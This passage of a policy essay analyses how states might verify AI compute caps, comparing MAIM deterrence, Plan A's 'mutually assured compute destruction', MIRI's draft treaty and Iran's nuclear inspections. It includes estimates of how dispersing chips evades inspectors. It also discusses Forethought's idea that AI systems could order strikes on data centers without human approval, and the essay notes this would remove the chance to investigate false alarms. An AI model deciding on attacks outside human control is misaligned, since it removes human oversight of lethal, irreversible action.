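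Suppose a state gives inspectors a list of its data centers with chip counts but no addresses. One entry has 200,000 H100s, which would draw about 300 megawatts. If a rival's analysts can estimate a site's power from satellite images to within a factor of 1.4, their estimate for that site could be anywhere from 214 to 420 megawatts, and several campuses could match. If better analysis reduces the error to 10%, the range is 273 to 330 megawatts, and perhaps only one campus fits. The inspectors can then confirm the declaration more reliably, but the rival can also work out the address.

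In the simplified model, an agreement was possible when the inspected state lost 20*d* points from exposure. If new software gave inspectors a 50% better chance of detecting violations from the same records, but tripled the harm a rival could do with them, the loss for any given chance of detection would double to 40*d*, and the agreement would no longer be possible. If the software instead doubled detection without increasing the harm, the loss would fall to 10*d*, and the state could accept much closer inspection.

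Daley is therefore warning about one possible result of progress, and the outcome depends on which data the software can access. Analysis inside a neutral data center that returns only a verdict might improve detection with little extra exposure. The same software in the hands of an intelligence agency, which could combine the records with satellite images and stolen messages, would probably do the opposite. An agreement could restrict what the secretariat releases, but negotiators would have to assume that rivals will analyze every published figure with much better tools in a few years.

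### When exposure is part of the plan

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to see and damage each other's most threatening projects, so they do not regard exposure as mainly a drawback. They propose formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own defenses so that neither could escape retaliation. In SALT I, the arms talks that produced that treaty, each side also accepted the other's reconnaissance satellites.

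They argue that transparency would protect ordinary data centers, since a state that could tell which ones served customers would not need to attack them all. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to check for hidden military deployments. The threat of sabotage would also give governments leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to depend on spies.

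Coe and Vaynman's model still applies, but governments would weigh exposure differently. If both governments want the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable, neither loses much by revealing where those projects are. This argument is strongest for large campuses that satellites can already find. It is weaker for small sites, spare capacity and network defenses, because disclosing them could also help an enemy damage a country's military or economy.

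Daley doubts that mutual vulnerability would carry over easily from nuclear weapons to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because the two sides were roughly equal and accepted that neither could win. In AI, the leader might expect a small advantage to become permanent, and warning its rival would reduce that advantage. So the leader would have little reason to offer transparency, even though a government in second place would welcome it.

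Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that the leader cannot expect a permanent advantage, because its rivals would sabotage the project first. The disagreement then depends on whether the leader thinks it can keep the project secret. A leader that expects rivals to notice and stop a bid for dominance anyway can lower the risk of a mistaken attack by showing them which sites are harmless. But if it thinks it can finish unnoticed, it has a strong reason to hide the facts that both a nervous rival and an inspector would want.

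## Can a state keep the option to strike and still obtain the information a cap needs?

A government can both threaten and inspect a rival's data centers, at least for a while. Nuclear inspectors worked in Iran until Israel attacked it in June 2025, and they have not returned to the bombed sites since. A threat may persuade a rival to open its largest data centers to inspectors, but satellites can already see those. It also gives the rival a reason to hide smaller ones, which inspectors need to know about to check a compute cap.

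### How a threat could lead to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that deterrence can provide one. Each state begins with its own spies and cyber units. Each would probably rather let both sides see and damage the other's projects than enter an all-out race that both treat as a national emergency. That shared preference could lead them to agree to inspections. If one side fortifies its sites instead, the other can increase the pressure. Once inspections exist, the threat of sabotage also helps enforce them.

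A state ready to strike would already have some of the information that inspectors need. The division in this table is an inference, since Hendrycks and Khoja do not list which information would serve both purposes.

| Subject | What a strike-ready state probably has | What a cap would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Addresses and rough power use | Access to the buildings |
| Number of chips | Estimates from power use and sales records | Counts on site and a reliable starting total |
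| Small or covert sites | Whatever its spies have found | Good evidence that no unknown site could break the cap |
| What the chips compute | Stolen messages or network access for a few projects | Usage accounting at every declared site |

In the example of a state with 3 million chips, a rival that knew only where the twelve campuses were would have located 80% of the chips. Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss only about 7,900 chips, so they would still have to find about 592,000 more. They would also have to set up a way to account for chip use from scratch, even at the twelve campuses. Strike-readiness would therefore provide a fairly small part of the data, and if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, its main contribution would be a motive for letting inspectors in.

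### The circularity objection

MIRI objects that it is circular to use the threat of an attack to get inspections, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes. A threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the red line. If the state needs inspections to tell, it must have them before it can use the threat to get them.

MIRI sees one solution, in which a state threatens things that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centers or targets outside the AI industry, until the rival accepts inspections. MIRI calls this apparently unprecedented and expects governments to resist such blackmail. The state would also be moving from deterrence by denial, which tries to make a forbidden project fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable,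 so the state would give up one of MAIM's main attractions.

The objection is strongest when the red line is automated AI research, which may look from outside like ordinary work serving customers. It is weaker for activities that outsiders can partly see, such as building a very large data center. A government could also make refusing inspections the red line, since a refusal is public. That would remove the circularity, but the government would then be threatening to attack a site that might be harmless, and the rival might doubt that it would follow through.

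MIRI warns that even if the threat worked, information obtained under coercion would need the utmost scrutiny. A coerced government has good reason to show inspectors only the sites it is willing to lose.

### Why a threatened state might hide its chips

A state that expects an attack can bury its data centers, spread its chips among more sites, or keep some sites secret. Burying a site makes it harder to bomb, but inspectors can still enter it if the owner lets them. If a state spreads its chips out but declares every site, inspectors have more places to visit and equip. Secret sites are the most serious problem for a compute cap, because inspectors cannot check sites they have not found.

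Suppose the state in the example moved the 2.4 million chips at its campuses to 480 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 7.5 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects to overlook many sites even at 100 megawatts. If the state declared none of the sites and inspectors had a 99% chance of finding each one, they would still miss an average of 4.8 sites, or 24,000 chips. That is about three times as many as inspectors can overlook under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

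A cap could therefore work with data centers that are very hard to destroy, as long as inspectors could enter them, whereas MAIM needs data centers to stay vulnerable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids deliberate concealment that impedes national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). That might rule out some buried sites, but it would not stop a government from fortifying a known site. A government that cared only about the cap might welcome a rival's fortifications, since a rival that felt safe would have less reason to hide anything.

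### Inspections in Iran before and after the strikes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, so Iran is a natural test of their argument. Its earlier history partly supports them. Scher and colleagues recount that the United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and that the United Nations imposed several rounds of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015, after this pressure, but it also got relief from most of the sanctions in return. According to Astral Codex Ten, the agreement barely lasted two years.

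Before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA had a precise estimate of Iran's most dangerous material. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the figure as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on the day the attack began.

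They canceled the visit. That September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections, and announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume them (IAEA, 2025). In November Grossi welcomed new access to undamaged facilities, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that the agency's report that month found no steps by Iran to carry out the September agreement, which Iran had publicly called void. In February 2026 the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency and Western governments believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60% had survived.

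A second war, which began on February 28, 2026, also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. According to the agency's report of November 13, 2026, as described in Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify the state of the uranium 17 months after the first strikes. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5%. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) describes the plant as underground.

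Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. A government that only wanted to delay the program might call that a success, but one that wanted to confirm a limit on enriched uranium would know much less than before the strikes.

Iran let inspectors in for years while under threat of attack, so a threat does not always prevent inspections. Since the attack, however, Iran has given the continuing threat as its reason for refusing them. In November it told the agency that talks could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. This may be partly an excuse, since uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran something to bargain with. But after two wars, Iran can also reasonably worry that someone will misuse what inspectors learn.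 It asked the agency to prevent this, and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its program.

### How far chips resemble uranium

An attack on an AI project could have a similar result. The attacker might destroy a large, visible data center but lose track of something much smaller, a copy of the model weights produced there, as happened with Iran's enriched uranium. The attacked state might then expel any inspectors and rebuild in secret.

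Chips are harder than uranium to hide for long, because a state has to power them to break a cap. Uranium can sit in a tunnel for years without electricity and still be useful. A state that stored its chips would also fall behind as newer ones came out.

But inspectors would start with much worse information about chips than they had about Iran's uranium. The IAEA gave its last estimate of that uranium to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, while the high end of ChinaTalk's range for the computing power available to China is more than twice the low end. If inspections stopped before anyone had made a reliable count of the chips, outsiders would not know how many were missing.

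Iran could not retaliate by destroying American or Israeli nuclear sites, but the United States and China could each attack the other's data centers. Each would also lose its inspectors in the other country if inspections ended. They might therefore be slower to attack than Iran's enemies were. If one of them did attack, though, the other would probably stop letting inspectors in.

### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

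The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to combine inspection and vulnerability to attack from the start, in what the project calls "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". Once existing chips were at sites that both the United States and China could audit, each country would deliberately build most of its new computing capacity where the other could easily destroy it.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains that the new American data centers would be in Mongolia, beside China, and the new Chinese ones in Canada, beside the United States. Neither country could defend its data centers there against the other. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own data centers as it withdrew, so that the other could not seize them. Both would then fall back on chips in "cold storage", a smaller reserve divided in roughly the same proportions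 as their computing power before the deal, so breaking the agreement should gain neither side much.

The chips could also have remote controls. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes American chips that would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and the United States would have the same power over Chinese chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches that the rival would control.

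Plan A needs so many new chips because it favors improving AI with more computing over improving it with better algorithms. A covert project can copy an algorithm more easily than a data center. Extra computing would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

This arrangement avoids MIRI's circle, because the governments would agree to inspections and vulnerability together. Neither would need spies to find the other's new data centers. Owners would also gain little by fortifying data centers they could not hold in a war. But a government could still hide chips at home, and inspectors would have to become more precise as the total grew.

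### Would either side destroy the data centers?

Forethought's main worry is speed. Plan A would pause most progress in AI software from about 2030 while the number of chips kept rising. Forethought calls the unused potential "dry tinder", because an intelligence recursion would go much faster if the agreement failed. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes a recursion about five times as fast:

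speedup = 5ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tenfold increases in computing

Computing would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, giving a speedup of 5² = 25, and another hundredfold by 2040, giving a total speedup of 5⁴ = 625. A recursion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. An inspection system that took 88 days to respond, as in the earlier example, would be too slow for either. Even a delay of a few days could let the violator copy its weights and new algorithms elsewhere before it lost its chips. The violator might also have disabled the remote controls in advance.

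Under Plan A, a government that detected a violation in time might still not punish it, because it could fear retaliation against its own data centers. The same fear holds each side back in a nuclear standoff. The losses would also go far beyond data centers. To keep the violator from quickly replacing its chips, governments would have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the economy.

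If both sides destroyed their new data centers, China would fall further behind the United States. Forethought reports that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power under the plan and China 20%. After the destruction, the United States would have 80% and China 8%. China would therefore have a strong reason to overlook an American violation, and the United States might be tempted to end the agreement even without a violation.

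*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, warns more generally that a government could misuse its power over the other country's computing in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI safety. It also faults the plan for saying little about how to settle disagreements short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two countries disagree over whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other. The critic adds that radar can show that missiles are on their way, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous.

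One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. The author still thinks research transparency and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments have to handle disputes case by case. That is a reasonable defense of a first draft, but leaders would want to know the procedure before they gave a rival the ability to shut down much of their economy.

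Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could decide when to bomb data centers, without waiting for human approval. This would make a strike faster and the threat of one more believable. It would also remove the chance to investigate a false alarm, and the false alarms discussed earlier could be far more common than real threats. Forethought also suggests that states stop building chips at first and improve AI slowly through software. States would then have fewer chips to destroy if the agreement failed, and inspectors would not have to keep up with a growing stock, but the improved software could leak to covert projects.

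Third countries also complicate the plan. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers placed in Canada partly because the United States could easily attack them there. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers would go if Europe caught up. If China could strike some of them but the United States could not, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

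*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's coauthors, cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk were constant. The coauthor puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement at around 20%.

### Warning without a cap

Daley examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China continue to develop AI, but each declares any training run above a set size in advance and lets the other monitor it. Undeclared runs of that size would be violations. Daley thinks this is most plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last, and if each would lose more from emergency efforts to catch up after a surprise than it would gain from secrecy.

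Besides advance declarations, this bargain requires the protected records, chip inventories and limited site access that Daley's technical secretariat would use. Inspectors would still face the hardest part of verifying a cap, which is becoming confident that no undeclared run is taking place, including at a covert site.

But measurement errors would matter less under Daley's bargain than under a cap. An operator whose legal run comes close to a cap risks a false accusation, whereas under the bargain it can declare the run and carry on. The governments could also set the threshold high, since they would only want to avoid large surprises. At 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could overlook about 79,000 of the example's 3 million chips, ten times as many as at 10²⁶.

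The warning would also be useful to an attacker. In the earlier example, sabotage caused four days of delay for every day of training remaining. If spies took 30 days to notice a 96-day run, an immediate attack would delay it by 264 days. If the state training the model had declared the run in advance, an attack on the first day could delay it by 384 days. A state that feared sabotage would hesitate to make a declaration that let an attacker add four months to the delay.

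A warning agreement could still help with the circularity problem, because an undeclared run would be a clearer red line than "automated AI research". It would not cover a recursion that used inference without a large training run. It would be easiest to negotiate when neither side expected permanent dominance, which is when both have the least reason to strike. Daley argues that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could create that interest, so they disagree with Daley partly about whether fear would make governments cooperate or hide.

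### What the draft treaty permits against a violator

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes the option to strike, but also provides milder steps. A country with a complaint first notifies the country it suspects, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then approve a challenge inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. If the Council agreed at once, inspectors could arrive about six days after the complaint. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

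If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows devices on the chips that would let the Council switch the chips off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Doing so could stop a project without destroying anything, although a violator would probably try to disable the devices first.

The draft authorizes "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A country may use them if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target can be a country outside the treaty. Except in emergencies, other measures such as sanctions must come first. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the attack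 to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

The Council reviews the attack, but the draft does not say that the Council must approve it first. This matters most between the United States and China. Because the Council acts by consensus, either could block a finding against itself, but the other could still attack on its own evidence. Scher and colleagues say they made these powers explicit because deterrence is central to the agreement and clear rules may prevent misuse. It is doubtful that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after losing its most valuable data centers.

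The draft would also give potential attackers much of the information they would want. Its technical body must pass everything it learns, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China. Each country would therefore receive the addresses of the other's declared sites and a good idea of what happens there.

Under the draft, a country that resorts to force must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the violator has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips involved. It must also stop if it decides for itself that the threat has passed. The first two conditions would usually require inspectors to return to a country that had just been attacked. The draft at least gives that country a reason to readmit them, since this could end the attacks. Iran, however, has so far insisted that the threats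 end before inspectors return.
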